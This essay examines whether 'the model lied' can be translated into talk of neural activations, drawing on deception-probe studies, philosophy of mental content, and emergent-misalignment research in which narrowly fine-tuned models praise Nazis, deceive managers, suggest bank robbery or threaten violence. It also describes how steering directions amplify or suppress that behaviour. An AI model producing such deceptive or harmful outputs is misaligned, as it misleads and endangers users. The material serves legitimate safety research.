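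Behaviour can mislead people without being strategic. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run out to play. Perhaps it wants its owner to believe something false, or it has only learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, the second explanation becomes more likely. Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been trying to fool the monitor, or just have picked up a habit of writing critically about some groups.

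Role-play causes another problem. In one test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A model that denies this may be deceiving its manager or writing dialogue for a character who deceives his manager. In a similar test from another benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent, assured the President that some classified documents were safe, and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher.

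A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. They think it had come to believe this. If so, the statement was false but honest. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the benchmark's characters when they told it to stop role-playing.

In each of these cases the output is clear, but it is hard to label because the label depends on what the model believes and wants. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Researchers know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. And if a model only produces text, they have no other actions to compare with what it says.

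Smith and colleagues consider some ways round the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, but they would still have to know its beliefs. They could also rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This works when a model writes that it plans to deceive, but any deception it didn't write about would be labelled honest, so a probe might learn to detect only written plans. Smith and colleagues don't think the difficulties are insurmountable, and they hope for clearer examples from models that take actions as well as produce text.

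Until then, a deception probe depends on labels that already use the concepts of belief and intention. Natarajan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that contrasting instructions capture deceptive intent. This may be right, but a model that follows an instruction to say false things might intend only to follow the instruction.

### Correlation, identity and translation

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and find a direction in activation space that a model's activations point along when, and only when, it lies. Suppose also that adding this direction makes an honest model lie, and removing it makes a lying model honest. The researchers would have found a cause of lying, and perhaps a very useful one, but not what "lying" means. Similarly, "she took a bribe" does not mean "she lied", even if the bribe caused her to lie.

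They might make a stronger claim, that the state is the lie and not just its cause. Physicists make such a claim about the temperature of a gas. In an ordinary gas, the mean energy of the molecules' movement from place to place is

mean of ½mv² = (3/2)kT

where m is a molecule's mass, v its speed, T the temperature in kelvins and k a constant. At 27°C, or 300 kelvins, this comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. Heating the gas does not first raise its temperature and then, as a further effect, speed up its molecules. There is one change, which one can describe in two ways.

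Yet this was a discovery about heat, not about what people had meant by "27°C". The radiation inside a hot furnace also has a temperature, though it isn't made of molecules, and people did not have to change the meaning of the word to say so. Similarly, someone who has never heard of activations can understand the accusation that a chatbot lied, and could make it against a machine of an entirely different design.

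The possible claims about lying can be compared with claims about a gas:

| Relation | In a gas | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The mercury in a thermometer rises as the gas gets hotter | The probe's score is usually high when the model lies |
| Cause | A flame under the container raises the temperature | Adding a certain direction makes the model lie |
| Identity | The temperature is the mean energy of the molecules, apart from a constant | The lie is a certain state of the network and its surroundings |
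| Translation | "Hotter" means "at a higher temperature" | "Lied" means "said what it believed to be false, in order to deceive" |

Only the last row concerns meaning, and its translation uses mental terms. To translate it fully into terms about components, someone would also have to define "believed" and "in order to" that way.

### What an activation is about

Identifying a lie with activations is also harder than identifying temperature with molecular energy, because a lie involves a belief about something and the energy of a molecule isn't about anything. The model must believe, for example, that the documents are missing or that the number is 1. Some state of the network would therefore need to have that content.

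In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that this would require knowing more than which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. Philosophers call states such as beliefs and desires propositional attitudes. Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", a running list of a system's most important attitudes.

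Current methods are far from putting "the model lied" in terms of activations. The features in attribution graphs mostly correspond to concepts, such as "rabbit". Probes can test for a whole proposition, such as whether there is a black piece on a certain square of an Othello board, but the researcher has to choose the proposition in advance and know when it is true. Chalmers adds that it is not obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals. This is a large gap because lying requires an intention.

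Even a successful probe doesn't explain why a state has one content and not another. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary network called StopSignDetector. Programmers train it on two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without, until a light blinks for the stop signs. The light is actually triggered by some property of the pixels, called S, which may be too complicated for any human being to grasp. S and stop signs go together almost perfectly in the training photographs, but elsewhere one can occur without the other. Bits of coloured tape on a sign, or changes to the pixels that no one can see, may stop the light from blinking.

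Now suppose that someone alters a photograph of a speed-limit sign so that it has S, and the light blinks. If the blink means "stop sign", the network has made a mistake. If it means "S", the network is right. Cappelen and Dever warn that even the word "misclassification" assumes an answer. Philosophers have several theories of what gives a state its content, and they give different verdicts on this photograph:

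| What fixes the content | What the blink means | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Causal links to the world | S, if content is whatever makes the light blink | The network could hardly ever be wrong |
| The function it was trained for | "Stop sign", because the programmers wanted to find stop signs | S sorted the training photographs just as well |
| Its role in the system | "Brake", if the light controls a car's brakes | The meaning changes if someone connects the light to a camera |
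| The best overall interpretation | "Stop sign", if this makes the best sense of the system and its use | Two interpretations may be equally good |

Chalmers reports that few philosophers expect causes or use alone to determine content. Causal links work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves more than one content possible. More and more theories therefore combine the two.

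In Jayabahu's game, whether the activations in a conversation with a rival represent the true number depends on the theory of content. They do if content depends on correlation, because a probe can recover the number from them perfectly. If content depends on role, nobody knows yet, because nobody has tested whether the model uses that information to choose its answer.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that no one can find a system's content by looking at its internal computations, because content depends on external factors. The best-known argument for this sort of view is Hilary Putnam's, which Chalmers recounts. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its seas looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth who believes that there is water in the sea, but the belief would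 be about the other liquid. The network that adds modulo 113 is a simpler example, since it would still add perfectly if researchers doubled the number assigned to every token. If content depends on surroundings, two models could have identical activations even though only one of them is lying.

Chalmers thinks interpretability researchers could handle this problem by including facts about the environment in their interpretations, or by using descriptions that avoid it, such as "the clear liquid around here". Both suggestions are reasonable if the goal is to understand a model. But the first no longer translates "the model lied" into activations alone, and the second still describes the state by what it is about rather than by its activation values.

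A system's surroundings may help to fix what a belief is about, but its internal organisation helps to determine whether it has a belief at all. A huge table that stored a reply for every possible conversation might print the same false sentence as a scheming model, but it would be odd to say that the table believed otherwise. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, makes a related point about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his handler's unconscious cues. Whether a system understands something depends on how it produces its answers as well as on the answers.

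### When a state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, or something like one. The state should be accurate, at least on subjects the model has information about. It should be coherent, so that the model does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across different subjects. And the model should use it in producing its output.

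These conditions help show what the probe experiments have achieved. Jayabahu's second probe did as well as possible on accuracy, but only for a single number that the prompt supplied, and the experiment provided no evidence about use. Kumar was looking for deception rather than belief, but those probes failed to transfer between subjects, and under the uniformity condition a failure of this kind would count against a candidate belief.

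A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and for Herrmann and Levinstein, the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. This suits their purpose of guiding research, but it makes the conditions unsuitable as a translation. A translation of "the model lied" would have to specify how accurate and uniform a state must be for the claim to be true, and the ordinary meaning of "believe" doesn't include these thresholds.

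Smith and colleagues use a more relaxed notion of belief, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. A separate internal representation of the belief might be enough, but it is not required. For example, they describe a person who realises at the office that he has left his keycard at home. He believes it is at home, but there may be no fact about whether he believes it is in the bedroom, or on some flat surface. If so, even a perfect description of his brain would not pick out exactly one proposition as the content of his belief.

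The same view allows for lies with no common mechanism. A chess program may often make discovered attacks, moving one piece out of the way so that another threatens something. An opponent can learn to expect this, although the program has no component for discovered attacks and finds each one by searching through possible moves. Smith and colleagues do not think language models work quite like this. But if a model's lies were similar, "it tends to lie when asked about its mistakes" could be true and useful even though no probe could find a state that all the lies shared.

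### Two ways to avoid the translation

A reductionist can answer that ontological reduction doesn't require translation. Nobody thinks that temperature is something more than the motion of molecules just because "temperature" and "mean molecular energy" differ in meaning. Likewise, a lie could be a state of a network and its surroundings whatever the word "lie" means. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the failure of translation as evidence against ontological reducibility. One drawback is that the reductionist can no longer say that talk of lying is just shorthand for talk of activations, since that is a claim about meaning.

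The reductionist also faces a problem that depends on how general the identity is. Token identity is the claim that each particular lie is some particular set of events in a network and its surroundings. This is easy to accept, but it doesn't help researchers recognise the next lie, which might be a quite different set of events. Type identity is the claim that lying in general is a single kind of state, as the temperature of any ordinary gas is the mean energy of its molecules. If this were true, researchers would know what to look for, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Natarajan and colleagues got much better results from separate probes for different kinds of deception, and Kumar could not capture deception with a single direction. Lying might still be a more complicated kind of state, or a type identity might hold only for one model.

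A sceptic can answer instead that "the model lied" is only a figure of speech, like "the car refused to start". If the model has no beliefs, the sentence isn't literally true and there is nothing to translate. The usual argument against a language model having beliefs is that it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selects organisms for leaving descendants, yet humans form true beliefs, partly because these help them do so. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, credits the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner with identifying the similar mistake of concluding that a system has no legitimate higher-level description because it has a lower-level one.

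Neither reply shows that models have beliefs, so the sceptic may still be right. But talking as if they do is more useful than the figure of speech about the car. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who says that Gemini "thinks" he is using a different software tool, corrects this in the prompt and gets better code. Saying "it lied" also helps us predict what a model will do. A model that was merely mistaken about the documents will probably repeat the mistake when someone else asks, whereas one that lied to the President may well tell a colleague the truth.

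The sceptic therefore needs another way to distinguish lies from mistakes. One option, which Smith and colleagues mention, is to measure only behaviour, such as whether a model acts differently when it is more obvious that someone is testing it. They point out that this would no longer strictly be detecting deception. As a compromise, Chalmers suggests speaking of goals and representations in a sense that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. One could then define a substitute for lying, in which a system produces a sentence it represents as false because doing so serves a goal of making someone accept that sentence.

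This avoids the question of whether models have minds, but "represents as false" and "goal" are still words about content. Chalmers accepts that someone might predict everything a model does from its algorithm alone, without using such words, but argues that this person would not have explained why the model behaved as it did, and would miss generalisations that hold across many different computations. The sceptic can drop the word "belief" and lose little, but dropping content altogether would mean giving up those generalisations.

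## Narrow training that makes a model misbehave broadly

A lie is a single reply, but people also explain a model's behaviour over many replies by describing its character. Researchers have offered this kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They took models that gave harmless answers and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a small dataset) to do one narrow thing badly. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to the dataset. Researchers call behaviour misaligned when it goes against what people want from a model, and "emergent" here means only that nobody trained the broad misbehaviour directly.

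### Six thousand insecure programs

In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asked for help with a programming task and the answer contained code with a security flaw. The user had not asked for a flaw, and the answer did not mention it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, recall that the fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

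According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions the researchers registered in advance. The 6 per cent figure is the better guide to how far the misbehaviour spread, because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards to show interesting behaviour. The original model's rate was 0 per cent, according to *EXPERT REACTION*, Scimex's press summary of the study.

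The experiment also had two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the other control, the users in the training data asked for the same insecure code but said they needed it for a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, though the answers were nearly identical, so the flawed code could not be the whole cause. The stated purpose changed what the answers suggested about whoever wrote them, since supplying flawed code for a class is helpful, while slipping it into a stranger's program is careless or malicious.

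### A shift in character

A language model first learns to continue texts by every kind of author, including villains and con men. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. According to the character explanation, fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the model towards the kind of author who would write such code, and that author would also give bad answers about money or medicine.

An example with invented numbers shows why a narrow dataset could have such a broad effect. Suppose a malicious author leaves a flaw in half of their programs and an ordinary author in one out of fifty. Each flawed program multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by 0.5/0.02 = 25. If the odds began at 1 to 999, three flawed programs would raise them to 25³ to 999, or about 16 to 1. But if the user has asked for a flaw, both authors would supply one, so the odds don't change. Training doesn't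 perform this calculation, but it does make the flawed answers more probable, and one way to do that is to shift the model towards authors who would give them.

The explanation predicts that the same harmful content will have different effects depending on who seems to be speaking. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this without fine-tuning, by putting eight pieces of harmful advice in the prompt. When the advice appeared as examples of the assistant's own answers, the model's later answers were misaligned 32.4 per cent of the time for financial advice and 33.8 per cent for sports advice. When the same words appeared as documents, the figures were 0.7 and 1.0 per cent. An explanation based only on the text's harmfulness would not predict this difference.

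The classroom control has held up less well. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the classroom version, does give misaligned answers if the new prompt also says the task is for educational purposes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the classroom version between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent, the opposite of what we would expect from the character explanation. These rates are low and come from one small model, but they show that a stated good purpose does not always prevent the effect.

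### Finding a feature for it

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside the network. They first produced the effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank.

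To compare the model before and after fine-tuning, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This resembles the transcoder that Anthropic used on Haiku, but it reconstructs the activations of one layer instead of imitating the neurons' output. Theirs had 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 that had increased most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then tested each of these by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the activation vector at every token:

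h′ = h + αd

A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. For each feature, the researchers used the largest effect they could get while keeping incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less. They selected the ten features that had the most control over misalignment.

The researchers worked out what the features represented only afterwards, by reading the texts that activated them most. The strongest feature, which ranked tenth for its increase in activity, responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round safety training by asking the model to play a role. The researchers named it "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

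*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Steering a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. In misaligned models, steering a single feature brought the rate of misaligned answers almost back to its original level.

### One direction or several

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used a simpler method. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they collected a fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers and subtracted one average from the other:

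v = (mean of h on misaligned answers) − (mean of h on aligned answers)

Adding v to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing v from several models trained on different datasets made them more aligned. They called the directions extracted from different models convergent because the directions were alike, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If every such model had moved in the same direction, "it moved along v" would be a short component-level explanation of their misalignment.

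Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the directions converged because the datasets were alike. In the datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, users always ask for advice. In an Olmo model with 32 billion weights, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with an average of −0.04. In a Qwen model, just rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the similarity with the original direction to 0.46.

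They then fine-tuned Olmo on bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing this model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead increased it to 15.28 per cent. This is strong evidence that no single direction accounts for all emergent misalignment, though it doesn't undermine the finding that each model has its own direction that matters.

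Nadaf's experiment suggests that these models may still have something in common. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had a Qwen model read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. He used the average difference in activations to find a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including code. The sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. When he blocked the shared directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues compared directions produced by fine-tuning, whereas Nadaf compared directions produced by descriptions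 of a speaker, so both results may be right. However, all of Nadaf's results come from one model.

### Why training takes the general route

A third explanation is that misbehaving in general is easier to learn than misbehaving on one subject. This would explain why the model doesn't just learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, which neither a character nor a feature explains. A dataset of bad medical advice, for example, contains no questions about other subjects, so a model that gives bad advice about everything fits the data as well as one that gives bad advice only about medicine. The narrower model also has to learn to limit the bad advice to medicine.

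In a second study, published in 2026, Soligo and colleagues found that, by measures of efficiency and stability, the general solution was easier to reach. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, reports that the general solution also consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow task. Unlike the other two explanations, this one predicts that training will rarely settle on a narrow solution that fits the data equally well.

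Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for such a solution. They repeatedly fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. None of the 29 reported schedules produced a model that fitted the data as well as another model but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. The result supports the explanation, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and other changes to training might still produce a narrow solution.

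Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide evidence on the other side. They saved copies of their models during fine-tuning on insecure code and found that, on average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before any misalignment was detectable. If the general lesson were easier in the sense that models learn it first, misalignment should have appeared earlier. A defender can reply that "easier" describes the solution that training ends up with. The network that learned to add modulo 113 also reached its more efficient solution late, and Betley and colleagues compared emergent misalignment with grokking. The reply is reasonable, but ease alone does not explain why the timing varies with the data. When the models were trained on bad medical advice, misalignment was detectable after they had learned only about 39 per cent of the task.

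In Nadaf's experiment, the model with the shared directions blocked also failed to learn the bad advice it was training on. This fits the idea that it normally learns the narrow task by way of the general one, though the block may have made that kind of learning impossible.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that fine-tuning weakens the effects of a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, as models that started out better aligned worsened more. But the loss of safety training doesn't seem to explain all of the misalignment. When Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and fine-tuned it on the same bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

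### The autonomy test on a real model

We can apply Robertson's test here by treating a misaligned answer to an unrelated question as the outcome. The test's result depends on which higher-level state we hold fixed.

Suppose we explain a model's broad misbehaviour by saying that it learned from insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and on secure code for comparison. They trained each open model twice, with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another model scored the results for alignment from 0 to 10. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code. The table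 gives the difference between the two versions' average scores for the five open models in which it was significant at least once.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
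| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

GPT-4o also became misaligned, with a gap of 2.38, but seven of the open models showed no significant gap with either seed. So the test fails for this state. "It learned from insecure code" doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 talks about guns, because most of the other models learned from the same code and don't. The random seed can matter even for a single model, as in Llama-3.1-70B, where changing the seed doubled the gap.

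*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models it tested, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. All four were large or commercial, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the effect grows with size. But size matters less with other training data. Bad medical advice made all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models misaligned, and Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time from a model with 14 billion weights.

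Now suppose the state is "the model has taken on a malicious character". Models that stayed harmless are no longer counterexamples, because they aren't in that state. The remaining models behave more alike. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with 1,344 answers from each. The rates of misaligned answers were 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent respectively, and 29.5 per cent overall. If all three models have the character, learning which dataset a model was trained on should change one's estimate of its misalignment rate by at most about five percentage points, so the equation holds approximately but not exactly.

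The character explanation could pass too easily. If a model's bad answers are the only evidence that it has a malicious character, that character fails Woodward's requirement that it be distinct from the outcome. The explanation therefore needs other evidence of the character.

Wang and colleagues report two signs of a persona besides the misconduct itself. The first comes from models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. After training that rewarded bad answers, this reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another personality, such as a "bad boy persona". The second is the toxic persona feature. When only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already more active, though the models still gave no misaligned answers on the main test. The feature is therefore distinct from the conduct, but an increase in its activity is not enough to predict misconduct, because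 the size of the increase matters.

### A character that comes and goes

The test becomes harder to pass when the outcome includes which questions get a bad answer. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when nine-tenths of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When it had to write its answers as text inside a Python program, the figure was 25 per cent. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. None of the model's answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7 per cent were when the person was on a fishing trip.

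Saying that the model "has a malicious character" cannot explain these differences, because the model is the same in both conversations. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models also learn "conditional personas", which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. This would explain the differences without referring to the weights, since the added detail, about fish and Python, comes from the training data rather than the network's components.

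Li and colleagues propose a more exact measure of resemblance:

distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

Here h is the original model's activation vector for a new prompt, and μ is its average vector for the prompts in the fine-tuning data. Researchers can calculate both before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the fine-tuning data tended to receive less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out some of the variation between individual answers.

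They take this as evidence against the character explanation. When they told the original models to be evil, instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. But that average covers four models whose correlations ranged widely, from −0.66 to +0.69. The comparison does count against a single evil character that appears everywhere, but not against a conditional one, which should fade as prompts become less like the training data.

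Another of their experiments is harder to explain in terms of character. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight usual questions, which hardly changes what a question means. They took 30 answers to each version and scored them for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The range of scores across versions of the same question, averaged over the eight questions, was between 52 and 74 points, depending on the model. People do not become much more or less malicious because a question ends with a stray syllable. A description that mentions only the model's character and the meaning of the question therefore leaves out something with a large effect on the answer.

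Li and colleagues partly predicted this effect by fitting a direction to the original model's activations. The direction's correlation with harmfulness was between 0.53 and 0.75 for random tokens, and between 0.33 and 0.42 when they paraphrased the question. The prediction is still far from complete, but for this outcome the activations add information that the character explanation lacks, as they did for the chemical names in the invented example of refusals.

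Other superficial details matter too. In Li and colleagues' experiments, changing only the format of the training data, for instance from advice to code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially shift the measured rate. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model, and that training it on new bad advice then didn't misalign it again. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in measurement and data, so it shouldn't all count as evidence that the weights matter.

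The case for autonomy is therefore good when the outcome to be explained is broad. If someone asks why a model that learned to give bad advice about cars now recommends robbing a bank, the answer "it has shifted towards a malicious character" applies to models with different weights and training data, and perhaps with unrelated directions for misalignment. The lack of a single direction that fits all of them even supports the character explanation, because it suggests that different internal changes can produce the same broad conduct. But the details of that conduct differ. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a wish for control, whereas those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Saying that both are malicious does not explain this difference.

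### Whether the feature replaces the character

A component-level explanation might make talk of character unnecessary. For example, "the toxic persona feature became more active" refers to something that researchers can measure and change. Zhang and colleagues think that talk of personas may be more correlational than mechanistic. Steering partly answers this complaint, because intervening on the feature shows that it affects the model's answers, but this doesn't establish that the feature is a character.

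The researchers needed the idea of misalignment to find the feature, but not the word "persona". They selected the feature by its increase in activity and its effect on misalignment, and could have kept calling it number 10. They defined misalignment as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts, and had another model apply this definition to the answers. The direction that Soligo and colleagues found also depends on the idea of misalignment, since someone or something must sort the answers into misaligned and aligned before taking the averages. Nadaf's method goes further by using descriptions of a character to find the directions.

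Researchers could still predict what happens when they amplify or suppress number 10 without its label, but the label connects results that would otherwise look unrelated. If the feature stands for a type of character, it makes sense that it responds to prompts that ask a model to play a role, and that models with bad training start to mention a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. The label also gives researchers a reason to look for stories, which the numbers alone would not, and it makes sense of the stories about villains and domination that Vetter and colleagues kept finding when they searched a million web documents for the origin of their features.

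The label "toxic persona" can also mislead. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. Amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods. Several of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment involved sarcasm, and none of the ten produced the same pattern of misconduct as any of the fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model's character, if it has one, is therefore some mixture of these features, including the toxic persona feature.

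## Where the comparison with societies holds and where it fails

Writers often explain an AI model by comparing it to an ant colony, a market or a society. They reason that since no ant understands the colony and no single trader sets the price of wheat, nobody should expect a model's neurons to explain what it does. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) applies the comparison to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It describes "microsocieties" inside these models and says that "robust reasoning is a social process, even when it occurs within a single mind".

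*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason by simulating debates between perspectives with different personalities and expertise. The researchers also amplified these conversations, and concluded that the debates account for the models' advantage on hard problems. But the debaters are voices in text the model generates, all produced by the same weights. They are part of the model's behaviour, so the finding leaves open how that behaviour relates to neurons.

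The comparison supports applying a conclusion about societies to a network only if the network has whatever made the conclusion true of societies. Having many interacting parts is not enough, since a gearbox has them too. The rise in interest rates was a good explanation of falling inflation because borrowers could have made other choices with the same result. Talk of cheques resisted translation because Anna and the teller had beliefs about cheques. These reasons are separate, so a network could resemble a society in one respect but not the other.

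### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

The comparison with societies is literal when a system's parts are AI agents that interact with one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play the naming game, which researchers use to study how a group can settle on a shared word with nobody in charge.

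A typical group had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, a program picked two of them at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five games, including its partners' choices. The prompt did not mention a group, and no agent gained anything from agreement beyond its own pair.

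The researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first, partners seldom chose the same letter. Agents that did match tended to repeat the successful letter with their next partners, some of whom then adopted it. Several letters remained common for a while, until the whole group settled on one. With three of the models, groups reached agreement within 15 rounds, or about 30 games per agent. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

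Groups settled on some letters more often than others. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which is easy to explain because single agents already preferred A. The researchers then offered only Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent that had not yet played any games chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference, but groups of these agents favoured M.

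To find out why, the researchers tested how a single agent would choose after different histories. After two games, eight histories are common and roughly equally likely. They form four pairs, and the two histories in each pair are identical except that Q and M are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would follow its last partner equally often after either history in a pair.

| First two games | Chooses the last partner's letter when it is M | Chooses the last partner's letter when it is Q |
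|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

In every row the agent is more willing to follow its partner to M than to Q. The probability of M in the third game is the average over all eight histories:

(0.848 + 1.000 + 0.936 + 0.999 + 0.549 + 0.004 + 0.159 + 0.011) / 8 = 0.563

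From then on, agents meet M more often, match on it more often and so repeat it more often, until everyone uses it.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the group's bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. This is true of an agent with an empty memory, but the bias is visible in the table, which also describes a single agent. Everything the group does follows from how its members respond to their histories and who meets whom.

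### Predicting the group from one agent

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, turned this into a method. For each of four models, they measured the probability of each choice after every possible memory. They then simulated groups by drawing from these probabilities without running the models again, and the results agreed closely with those of real groups. For very large groups, they used an equation:

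dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

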